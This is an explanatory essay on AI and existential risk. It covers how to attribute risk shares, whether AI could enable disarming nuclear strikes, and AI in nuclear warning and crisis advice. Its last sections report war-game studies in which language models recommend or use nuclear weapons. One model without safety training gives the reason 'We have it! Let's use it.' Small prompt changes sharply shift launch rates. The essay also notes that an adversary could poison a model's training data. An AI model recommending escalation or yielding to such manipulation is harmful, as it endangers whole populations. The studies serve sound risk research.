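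Ord warned that people can exaggerate dangers that depend on a combination of events. If two independent disasters each have a one in a hundred chance of happening, the chance that both happen is one in ten thousand. He therefore thought that arguments about "double catastrophes" were hard to make convincingly unless one disaster made the other much more likely. His warning applies to a rare AI disaster coinciding with a pandemic, but applies less to the example above, where AI is a lasting condition that would already be present whenever the hazard struck.

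The effect on total existential risk is slightly smaller than 0.16 percentage points, because humanity can lose its potential only once. If all other hazards together carry a risk of 15% and are independent of this one, there is an 85% chance that none of them causes an existential catastrophe. AI's effect on this hazard then adds 0.85 × 0.16, or about 0.14 points, to the total.

However, independence is a strong assumption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which treats existential catastrophe as a family of outcomes, does not assume that these outcomes are independent and says that their probabilities cannot generally be multiplied together. For example, a war that failed to end civilisation could still make a pandemic more dangerous.

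### Gross harm and net effect

So far, the example has left out ways AI could reduce the risk. Suppose AI also helps survivors restore food supplies and medical care, and this halves, from 2.4% to 1.2%, the chance that the hazard leads to an existential catastrophe if it occurs. The hazard still has a 15% chance of occurring, so the existential risk is now 0.18%, slightly less than the 0.20% in a world without AI.

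AI now reduces the risk by 0.02 points on net, which makes it a security factor for this hazard. But it still has harmful effects. If people could prevent them and keep the help with recovery, the first chance would return to 10% and the second would fall to 1%, for a risk of 0.10%. Preventing the harm would therefore lower the risk by another 0.08 points, which a reader who saw only the net effect might miss.

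The gross harm has also fallen, from 0.16 points to 0.08, even though AI still multiplies the two chances by 1.5 and 1.2. It fell because the world recovers better, which makes each extra occurrence of the hazard less dangerous. An estimate of gross harm therefore depends on which benefits the researcher assumes are in place.

Whether to use the net effect or the gross harm depends on the decision. Someone choosing between more and less AI needs the net effect, including the benefits that a slowdown would delay. If the harmful uses can be restricted separately, the gross harm shows how much the restrictions could achieve. Harms and benefits are hard to separate when one system produces both. For example, the same satellite analysis can reassure a government that its rival is not preparing to attack and also show it where the rival's missiles are.

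Net effects can also differ between hazards. AI might lower the risk from pandemics but raise the risk from nuclear war, and its effect on total risk would then depend on how large each risk was to begin with.

### Why shares can add up to more than 100%

Ord's subtraction gives a factor's contribution in percentage points. Dividing that by the total risk gives the factor's share of the risk, which epidemiologists call an attributable fraction. In the first version of the example, which leaves out the help with recovery, AI's attributable fraction for the hazard is 0.16 ÷ 0.36, or about 44%.

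Attributable fractions can add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of a whole. Suppose that a pandemic can happen only if a malicious person wants to cause it and an AI model supplies knowledge that this person could not get elsewhere. Both are necessary, so each has an attributable fraction of 100%, and the two add up to 200%. Both figures are correct because each measures how much the risk would fall if that one cause were missing.

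A single case of disease often counts towards several risk factors. The Canadian study gives the example of cardiovascular disease due to a combination of smoking, inactivity and too little fruit and vegetables, which counts towards all three. Existential risk factors overlap in the same way.

The method of calculation can also make sums too high. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example, restated here for 1,000 imaginary people with a normal cancer risk of 1%. One exposure doubles the risk for 200 of them, and another triples it for a different 300. There would have been 10 cases anyway, and the exposures add 2 and 6, making 18. Together the exposures account for 8 of the 18 cases, or 44%. Yet a standard formula gives 17% for the first and 37.5% for the second, a sum of about 54%.

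Nobody in this example has both exposures, so no case has two of these causes. The excess arises because the formula calculates each fraction as though the other exposure did not exist, dividing 2 by 12 and 6 by 16. Dividing 2 and 6 by the actual total of 18 cases gives 11% and 33%, which add up to 44%. Researchers could make the same error if they estimated the shares of AI and climate change while ignoring the other factor each time. Using a common total would correct this error, but it would not reduce the 200% for the pandemic to 100%.

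Multiplication gives the right joint share for factors that act independently. *Incident type 2 diabetes attributable to suboptimal diet in 184 countries* subtracts each dietary factor's fraction from 1, multiplies the results and subtracts the product from 1. In the AI example, undoing only the first change would lower the risk from 0.36% to 0.24%, a fall of 33%. Undoing only the second would lower it to 0.30%, a fall of 17%. Adding these gives 50%, but the multiplication method gives 1 − (2/3 × 5/6), or 44%, which is AI's actual share. According to the diabetes study, this method can overestimate the joint share when exposures are partly correlated.

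Another solution is to leave the joint cases undivided. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* uses the "causal pie" model, in which a pie is a set of causes that together are enough to produce the disease, and each cause is a slice. The paper assigns weights to types of pie instead of single causes, so the weights sum to 100%. The imaginary pandemic has one type of pie, containing both the malicious person and the model, and that pie gets the full 100%. This method is accurate but gives no separate figure for AI.

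### Averaging over orders

One way to get a separate figure for each factor is to introduce the factors in sequence and credit each with what it adds. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, proposed dividing a total attributable fraction according to such an ordering. In the AI example, if the change in the chance of occurrence comes first, it gets 0.10 points and the other change gets 0.06. If it comes second, it gets 0.12 and the other change gets 0.04. The figures depend on the order because the change that comes second also receives the 0.02 points of interaction.

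Counting factors in a fixed order makes sense when there is a reason for that order, for instance if one factor leads to the other. Otherwise, an alternative is the Shapley value, which is the average of what a factor adds over all possible orders. It comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work on dividing the gains from cooperation. The first change gets (0.10 + 0.12) ÷ 2 = 0.11 points, and the second gets (0.04 + 0.06) ÷ 2 = 0.05. These add up to 0.16, so nothing is missing or counted twice. The result does not depend on an arbitrary order, and two factors that play exactly the same part receive equal shares.

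The averages still depend on the list of factors. In the imaginary pandemic, the malicious person and the AI model get 50% each. If the researcher adds the laboratory equipment, which is just as necessary, each of the three gets a third. The model's share falls even though the model is no less dangerous. The researcher also has to choose the alternative world beforehand, because the calculation can't determine whether to compare the present with no AI, a freeze or careful deployment.

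A Shapley value also does not measure what removing a factor would achieve. If a government cannot find the malicious person but can keep the dangerous knowledge out of the AI model, doing so would prevent the whole pandemic. The relevant figure for that government is therefore 100%, whatever the model's Shapley value is.

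## AI and the fear of a disarming nuclear strike

A state keeps its second-strike capability only if enough of its nuclear weapons survive an attack and someone can still order their launch. A disarming strike is an attempt to destroy those weapons before the state can use them. If AI made such a strike look possible, a government might protect itself in ways that made war more likely.

### How states protect their weapons

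A state can protect its nuclear missiles by keeping them in reinforced silos, moving and hiding them, or owning so many that some are bound to survive. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that these protections are getting weaker. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center policy brief summarising the article, gives figures for silos. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a reinforced silo. By 2017 the chance was about 90%, because submarines could determine their own position more precisely and missile guidance had improved. Meanwhile, arms cuts after the Cold War had left attackers with fewer targets.

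Silos became vulnerable without much help from AI, which made hidden weapons more important. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. The United States has missile submarines, silos and bombers, but no missile trucks. If a rival could find the submarines and trucks, little protection against a disarming strike would be left, and AI is good at finding things in large amounts of data.

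### From a better search to an earlier strike

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined this danger in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article and an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. China parades its missile trucks through Beijing, so photographs of them are easy to get, and engineers could use these photographs to train software to find the trucks in satellite images. In most unclassified models of a disarming strike, the attacker bombards the whole area where a truck might be, so narrowing that area reduces the number of warheads needed.

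A government that learns of such a search, or merely suspects it, can't easily check how well it works. It has to decide what to do about weapons that it may no longer be able to hide. Winter-Levy describes several possible responses, and Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a report for the RAND Corporation, describe others:

| Response | How it protects retaliation | How it adds danger |
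|---|---|---|
| Disperse the launchers and drive them faster | They are harder to find | Accidents become more likely |
| Cut radio contact with the launchers | Eavesdroppers have less to track | The government has less control over its forces |
| Let lower-ranking officers order a launch | Killing the leaders no longer prevents a reply | More people could launch by mistake |
| Build more warheads and decoys | The attacker has more to hit | Rivals may build more too |
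| Launch as soon as an attack seems to have begun | The missiles leave before they can be hit | A false alarm could start a war |
| Strike first in a crisis | The state uses its weapons before it loses them | The war has begun |

Most of these measures are defensive, but a rival could easily mistake them for preparations to attack. They also bring two aims of nuclear strategy into conflict. A prompt, overwhelming and nearly automatic response is the best deterrent against a surprise attack, but Geist and Lohn call the same arrangement "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces to show resolve.

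If AI let conventional missiles hit nuclear launchers, a government could threaten to destroy the launchers without threatening nuclear war. Geist and Lohn point out that this threat would be much more believable. The other side might give in, but it might also fire before it lost its weapons, retaliate after a strike that had only partly worked, or launch by accident under the strain.

### Why belief can be enough

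The other side could adopt any of the responses in the table just because it believes the search might work. Geist and Lohn suggest that a nearly effective system could be more dangerous than one that already works, because it increases uncertainty. Its owner may trust it too much, while its target still has weapons and may feel pressure to use them soon.

Geist and Lohn use Russia as their example. In 2015 Russian television showed, in a supposedly accidental leak, a plan for a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry an enormous warhead across an ocean and find its own way around American defences. Geist and Lohn read the plan as a sign that Russian leaders doubted whether their ordinary missiles could survive an American attack and get past American missile defences. Russia had also planned to rely on missile trucks and give up its large silo-based missiles, which each carry several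 warheads, but it later reinvested in the large missiles, apparently because its leaders had begun to worry about the trucks. Since the new missiles would probably not survive an attack in their silos without special defences, Russia has a stronger reason to launch them early.

Russian planners did fear a disarming strike, but AI was only one reason. They were also responding to accurate American weapons and missile defence, which would have given them reason to worry even if nobody had applied machine learning to satellite images. Their reaction is better evidence that states respond to capabilities they merely suspect than that AI has already changed any state's nuclear policy.

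A state can also frighten countries that it is not trying to disarm. The United States wants to be able to find the launchers of a minor nuclear power. According to Geist and Lohn, Russia and China fear that the same technology could develop into a threat to them. Even if American officials truthfully denied planning to use it against them, Russia and China could not confirm this.

### What the RAND workshops found

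Geist and Lohn based their report on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. The first group imagined nuclear rivalries up to 2040 and asked which uses of AI the rivals might want. In one scenario, Pakistan uses small nuclear weapons to make an Indian army withdraw. The second group, which included prominent AI researchers, discussed whether AI could find an enemy's launchers. The third included officials from the US Army, the Defense Department and the State Department, who considered how to respond.

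The participants broadly agreed that AI could seriously weaken nuclear stability by 2040, but disagreed on how. Geist and Lohn sorted them into three groups. "Complacents" thought the task too hard even for advanced AI, since data would be scarce and decoys would look too much like real launchers. "Alarmists" thought AI could upset the balance even if it only seemed effective, and some of them would never let an algorithm influence a nuclear decision. "Subversionists" concentrated on how an enemy could trick the AI, for example by corrupting its training data.

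Deception could lower or raise the risk of a nuclear strike. A state that was confident it could fool a rival's search for its weapons would have less reason to fear losing them, but a state that thought it could fool a rival's warning system might be tempted to attack. At the second workshop, a subgroup made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could make launchers vulnerable. Another subgroup, which included an expert on training neural networks to produce convincing fakes, disagreed because it expected states to be able to deceive the AI.

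The workshops help identify mechanisms, but they can't show how likely any of them is, because the participants were few and gave no probabilities. Geist and Lohn add that the AI engineers present were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so the Complacents may have been underrepresented.

The report also draws on a RAND model of attacks on missile trucks. Even if the attacker knows exactly where a truck is at launch, the truck can drive away while the warhead is in flight. If the flight takes ten minutes, the attacker would need three of the largest American submarine warheads, at 475 kilotons each, or five of the 100-kiloton type to cover the area one truck could reach. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could do the same, and even conventional weapons might work from a few minutes' flight away.

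In this model, better analysis alone does not make a disarming strike practical. The attacker also needs many large warheads, or weapons close to the launchers, and the other side would notice such weapons arriving. Geist and Lohn saw this as an opportunity for arms control, since states could agree to keep these weapons a certain distance from each other's launchers and could verify compliance.

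### More satellites, and what they miss

Satellites have improved quickly since then. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares two generations of commercial imaging satellites. France's SPOT satellites, launched from 1986, cost $200 million each, and two of them could photograph a given place once a day at a resolution of 10 metres. The company Planet now has 21 satellites that cost less than $5 million each. They photograph a place about six times a day at a resolution of half a metre, and Planet plans to increase this to up to 30 times a day.

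Thirty visits a day would leave an average gap of 48 minutes. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 32 kilometres in that time, and its crew could move at night or under cloud. Military satellites may do better, and drones or ground sensors could fill some of the gaps. Lieber and Press see this kind of sensor mix as the main change since the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles, but they accept that finding them remains a major challenge.

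Radar satellites work in the dark and through cloud, so they are the more serious threat to truck-mounted missiles. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald found several countermeasures that were cheap or already available, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles vulnerable enough to upset strategic stability. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he added that existing studies vastly underestimate the difficulty of tracking because they assume that crews don't move their missiles in the best way. It is harder to know whether real crews would do better than this in a crisis.

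The defender's methods can be simple. Lalwani mentions nets over roads and dummy trucks that look and move like real ones. The attacker has to watch each dummy and perhaps hit it, and the existence of dummies makes every other sighting less certain. In a war, the defender might also destroy some of the satellites, though this would be provocative.

AI may even help the side hiding its nuclear forces. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND report, argues that AI could work as a "fog of war machine" by making military deception more effective, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. New technology can also strengthen a second strike directly. Fetter and Sankaran expect large groups of small satellites, which would be much harder to destroy, to replace the few that nuclear forces rely on for warning and communication.

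### Finding submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks, mostly because seawater hampers detection. Radar hardly penetrates it, so navies rely mainly on sound, but only low-frequency sound travels far, and it becomes distorted on the way. Designers have also made submarines very quiet, and commercial shipping has made the oceans noisier. Winter-Levy notes that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other.

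AI could help find submarines by combining many weak signals, such as sonar recordings, small disturbances in the magnetic field and faint wakes that radar satellites pick up on the surface. Underwater drones could follow up the most promising traces, but these have limited endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away. To cover the oceans, a state would need an enormous number of drones or fixed sensors, some of them in waters where an enemy could sabotage them. The enemy could also mislead the search by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least another 20 years.

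Lieber and Press reply that, during parts of the Cold War, the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine that went on patrol. In their view, no hiding place is safe for ever. Winter-Levy agrees that, for a period between the 1960s and the 1980s, American tracking was better than people commonly acknowledge, but he attributes this partly to geography. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. American submarines did not have this problem. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to doubt the safety of American missile submarines.

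The two sides are partly talking about different countries. Lieber and Press themselves expect the strongest states to keep forces that can survive an attack, but think states with small arsenals will struggle to do so. The Soviet case partly supports them, because a major power's submarines were exposed for years before it adapted. But it does not show that anyone could have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal, which also included land-based missiles.

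### How many weapons survive a good strike

Suppose a state has 200 missile trucks, each carrying one warhead, and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each truck. On average, 10 trucks would survive. If each missile carried three warheads, 30 warheads would survive. By the RAND figures, the attacker would have to fire at least 600 large submarine warheads at the trucks, and would still have to deal with any silos, bombers and submarines the state had.

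If the outcome for each truck is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500. Raising the success rate to 99% reduces the average number of survivors to two, but the chance of destroying every truck is still only 13%. For an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.65% per truck.

The failures might not be independent, however, because the same software and satellites would have located all the trucks. In an extreme case, the search has a 95% chance of finding all 200 trucks and a 5% chance of finding none, perhaps because the defender has worked out how to fool it. Ten trucks still survive on average, but a reckless leader might find a 95% chance of complete success more tempting than the independent case, in which about ten trucks would almost certainly survive. Nobody could know in advance which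 case applied, because no country can rehearse an attack on another's entire arsenal.

Much of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument concerns the practical and political obstacles to a disarming strike. The attacker has to hit almost all of the enemy's nuclear forces within minutes or hours, without a realistic test and without alerting the enemy. Destroying the enemy's communications might not prevent retaliation, since British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister that may order it if the country has been destroyed. Lalwani doubts that a president would believe an AI system that claimed to have located every Chinese weapon. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the years when it alone had the bomb, partly because its leaders did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor.

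Strategists disagree about how much ten surviving warheads would matter. Many academics think losing ten cities would be so terrible that it hardly matters how many weapons the attacker destroyed. Supporters of "damage limitation", which Winter-Levy describes as long-standing American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. On the academic view, AI has to come close to perfection before it gives anyone a reason to attack, whereas under damage limitation every improvement has some value, so governments have reason to keep pursuing improvements and their rivals have reason to keep worrying about them.

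Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive, but they do not conclude that the world would be as safe as before. Deterrence would survive because states kept responding with more warheads, more decoys and riskier procedures. These responses can make a nuclear war more likely, through accidents and false alarms, and more destructive, through larger arsenals.

### If AI improves faster than states can adapt

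The reassuring argument also assumes that the defender has time to respond. According to Winter-Levy, the danger depends on whether AI turns into a military advantage faster than rivals can change their forces. If it does, a disarming strike may at times look unusually promising, and the threatened state may feel that it has to act before its position gets worse. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could undermine the assurance of retaliation that has restrained great powers since the late 1950s.

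Advances in software are especially hard for other countries to detect. They would see a country filling an ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence system, and would have years to react, but they might not notice if it applied better software to data it already had. A rival that didn't know about the improvement would not panic, but it wouldn't protect itself either. Once governments know that such an advance is possible, they may also suspect one that has not happened.

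Even a sudden breakthrough would leave some obstacles in place. AI can't change how sound travels through water, and armed forces need time to test a new system and plan around it. Geist and Lohn's participants thought the riskiest time would be just after AI made a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely. They expected the danger to fall as the systems became more reliable or people learned the systems' limits.

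### Nuclear arms in 2026

AI is arriving while restraints on nuclear weapons are weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. That month, the journalist Fareed Zakaria described in *The quiet collapse of global nuclear stability* how the treaties, habits and doctrines that had kept arsenals in check were breaking down.

China is also expanding its nuclear arsenal. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected its deliverable warheads to double from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. A larger arsenal is harder to destroy in one attack, so fear of a disarming strike may be one of China's motives. China could also want equal standing with the United States and Russia, or more freedom to act in its own region.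 The warhead numbers alone are not enough to determine how much each motive contributed.

Missile defence adds to the fear of a disarming strike. Winter-Levy said in late 2025 that the United States was discussing a system that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, though not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Such a system would do little against 200 missiles launched together, but if a first strike left only ten, it might stop several of them. Russian and Chinese planners therefore have to consider American sensors and interceptors together, since each makes the other more threatening.

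Several causes of this fear do not depend on modern AI. In a world with the same missiles, satellites and political quarrels, but where only people and older software analysed the data, silos would be just as vulnerable, because better guidance and navigation made them so. New START would very probably have expired anyway. Missile defence would still worry Russia and China, and states would still be hunting for mobile missiles. In the late 1980s, long before modern machine learning, an American research project tried to use the AI of the time to help bombers target Soviet missile trucks.

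AI would mainly change how quickly someone could turn large numbers of images and signals into a list of targets, and how quickly rivals thought this could be done. The first effect is probably growing, since FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report from an American think tank, found that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their spending on searching for mobile missiles. MacDonald's work suggests that defenders can offset much of this effect at low cost. Fear is harder to reduce, because a government can test its own nets and decoys but not its rival's secret software.

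## AI in nuclear warning, command and crisis advice

AI could distort a government's judgement about whether it is under attack and how to respond, even if all its missiles stayed hidden from a disarming strike. That judgement depends on nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to authorise and launch its own weapons.

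*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), identifies warning, targeting and decision support as three areas where armed forces use or might use AI. The details are mostly secret and vary between countries, but the path from sensor to launch order is similar enough to describe in outline.

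### From sensor to launch order

Warning of a nuclear attack usually starts with a satellite that detects the heat of a missile launch. Radar may confirm the missile some minutes later. Software has to distinguish missiles from harmless sources of heat, and AI might do this faster and more accurately than older programs. It can still report an attack that isn't happening or miss one that is, and making it more sensitive to real attacks usually produces more false alarms. Engineers have no recordings of a large nuclear attack to train it on, and few of nuclear crises. If they use simulations, the software learns what its designers think an attack would look like.

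Intelligence officers then try to interpret the alarm, for instance by checking whether the rival's bombers are moving. A language model, an AI system trained to produce text, could summarise thousands of reports and intercepted messages in seconds. But it might leave out the one report that contradicts the others, and a reader without time to open the originals would not notice. An enemy could also plant forged messages for it to find. Su and colleagues also warn that corrupted training data could skew a system's output, and that the error would be hard to spot because people can't easily trace how such systems reach their conclusions.

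Planners use this picture to draw up options. AI could match weapons to targets and estimate casualties for each plan. If the software cannot represent a private message to the rival, or a decision to wait for more evidence, the list of options may omit these choices.

The options then go to a leader, who may have only minutes to choose and might ask a language model what the rival will do next. SIPRI (2025) warned that automation may increase the risk of miscalculation if it pushes decision-makers to react faster. Faster analysis gives the leader more time to think only if nobody uses the time saved to demand a quicker decision.

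Finally, AI could affect the networks that carry orders to the crews. It could route messages around damaged links and help detect intruders, but it could also help people break in. An intruder might block an order to stand down or send false readings to the warning centre. Even a technical fault that cuts contact is dangerous, because officers might mistake it for the start of an attack, in which the enemy would want to destroy communications early.

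An error early in this sequence can look more convincing later. If the warning centre and the intelligence staff used the same faulty model, the leader might hear the same mistake twice and take the second report as confirmation.

### False alarms and automation bias

In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched several long-range missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors the alarm was false. He did not fully trust the new system, and he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles. The system did not account for how a nuclear war would probably begin. Su and colleagues cite the incident as an example of the danger of immature, partly automated warning. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too, so nobody knows whether he prevented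 a war.

Such doubt is valuable because real attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack comes on one day in a million, and that the warning system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true alarm. An officer who hears the alarm and knows nothing else should therefore put the chance of a real attack at about 1%. If AI reduced false alarms to one day in 100,000, the chance would still be only about 9%.

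Better software could also make officers more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose the old system raises 100 false alarms in a million days and the new one raises ten. If officers catch 99% of the old system's false alarms but only 80% of the new system's, because they have seen how well it usually works, two false alarms would get past them with the new system, compared with one with the old.

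The result depends on how much vigilance the officers lose. If they still caught 95% of the new system's false alarms, an average of half an alarm would get past them, and AI would have made warning safer. At 90%, the two systems would be equally safe. To find out whether a real crew would catch more or less than 90%, an armed force would have to test the crew and the software together, including with plausible false alarms.

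A false alarm mainly makes a nuclear war more likely, but it could also make any war that follows more likely to become an existential catastrophe. A government that wrongly believes it faces an all-out attack may launch most of its arsenal, so wars that begin this way could be larger than average.

### How AI could make warning safer

Systems without AI also make errors, because they rely on tired and frightened people using less capable software. AI could compare readings from many sensors at once and recognise a pattern that had caused false alarms before. Su and colleagues report the argument that it could also detect an attack or unusual activity sooner, giving leaders more time.

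One cautious design would let AI flag an alarm as possibly false but never raise one. This would reduce false alarms, but the software might sometimes flag a real attack as false. A state whose submarines would survive the attack can tolerate that mistake, because it can wait for a second sensor, or even for the first explosion, and still retaliate. A state that fears losing its weapons in a disarming strike can't wait so easily. It has the strongest motive to adopt fast, sensitive warning systems but is the least able to use them carefully. Su and colleagues note that fear of missing a stealthy strike could lead states to adopt AI more widely and quickly.

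AI might also help before a crisis starts. War games with human experts are expensive and infrequent, and analysts could use language models to cheaply explore many more ways a confrontation might escalate. That would be useful only if the models behaved enough like people, or if analysts knew how the models' behavior differed.

### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight imaginary nations, all controlled by the same language model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios. The scenarios began just after one country had invaded another, after a cyberattack, or with no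 prior event.

All the models escalated to some degree, often in sudden jumps, and built up their armed forces even in the neutral scenario. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose a nuclear attack, and such attacks made up about 0.1% to 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The share was about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its output for one nuclear strike gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept.

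These simulations had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. The models and the experts advised an American president in an imaginary crisis with China near Taiwan. By the second of two moves, a new AI weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The players could recommend anything from diplomacy to an invasion, but had no nuclear option.

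GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates that did not differ significantly from the experts'. For the newer models, this was true of only ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. Only some of the differences were towards violence. For example, all three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets.

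The models imitated a team of advisers poorly. Their simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the choices. However, the models made more aggressive choices when asked to write out the team's discussion first than when asked for the decision directly. A software engineer could change the prompt in this way without thinking of it as a change in military advice.

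### Higher stakes and newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave newer models control of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

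At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. At least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland, in 76%. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of them. When there was a deadline, it won 75% of its games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. Payne acknowledges that these scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

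Three moves in the tournament resulted in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. In those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes. The opponent saw the result but not that it was an accident.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. After each turn, both sides could see which moves had gained ground. A real leader deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon would also have to consider the deaths it would cause, how allies would react and the chance of being killed in return. The rules therefore explain part of the 95% figure, but not all of it, since GPT-5.2 showed restraint in the games without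 a deadline.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave models an even stronger incentive to launch. Nine models advised a country on the last move of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons, so a launch would guarantee victory without retaliation. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five other models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

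Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Adding only the instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, although the instruction contained no information about the opponent or the stakes.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test in which models made single decisions, with no score or winner. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. The researchers varied details such as the country receiving the advice and gave every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more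 common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference is not necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

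| Study | Situation | Incentive to escalate | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight nations over 14 days | Some nations have conflicting goals | At most about 0.2% of actions by models with safety training; about 7% by one without it |
| Payne | Two nuclear rivals over many turns | More extreme actions usually gain territory | In 95% of games |
| Touchent | One final move against a non-nuclear opponent | A launch always wins | 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, situation and language |
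| Jensen and colleagues | One decision in a crisis | No score or winner | Under 2% of answers |

The 2% figure is a share of answers, while the 95% figure is a share of games. In Payne's tournament, an average game had about 16 turns and two players, or roughly 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one strike. The difference in units therefore explains much of the gap. The rest may come from the rewards, the rivalry that builds up over many turns, or the choice of models.

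### What the games can show about advice

The games are most informative about how reliable a model's advice is. A leader who consulted one of these models in a crisis would probably see one answer, written in confident prose, with no sign that the next run might have recommended the opposite. An armed force can test for this before adopting a model by repeating each question, reordering the options and changing details that should not matter. Consistent advice could still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model in Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

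For a model's advice to cause a nuclear war, a crisis has to arise, the advice has to reach someone with the power to act on it, the model has to recommend something dangerous, and that person has to do it when they otherwise would not have. The games test only whether models recommend dangerous actions, and under artificial conditions, so they do not measure the probability of war. No human leader received the advice in the three 2026 studies, so those studies can't show how often a person would follow it.

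There is also too little evidence on what human advisers would have recommended in the same situations. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious, but Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts. If a model recommends nuclear threats in 10% of cases, whether it is safer than human advisers depends on whether they would do so in 2% or 20%. The results are also specific to the models tested, and Payne expected newer versions to replace the ones he used soon.

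### What armed forces use now

There is little public evidence that AI takes part in launch decisions. Analysts believe that AI in nuclear command is currently limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring, according to a report in The News (2026) on SIPRI's latest yearbook, but secrecy makes this hard to check.

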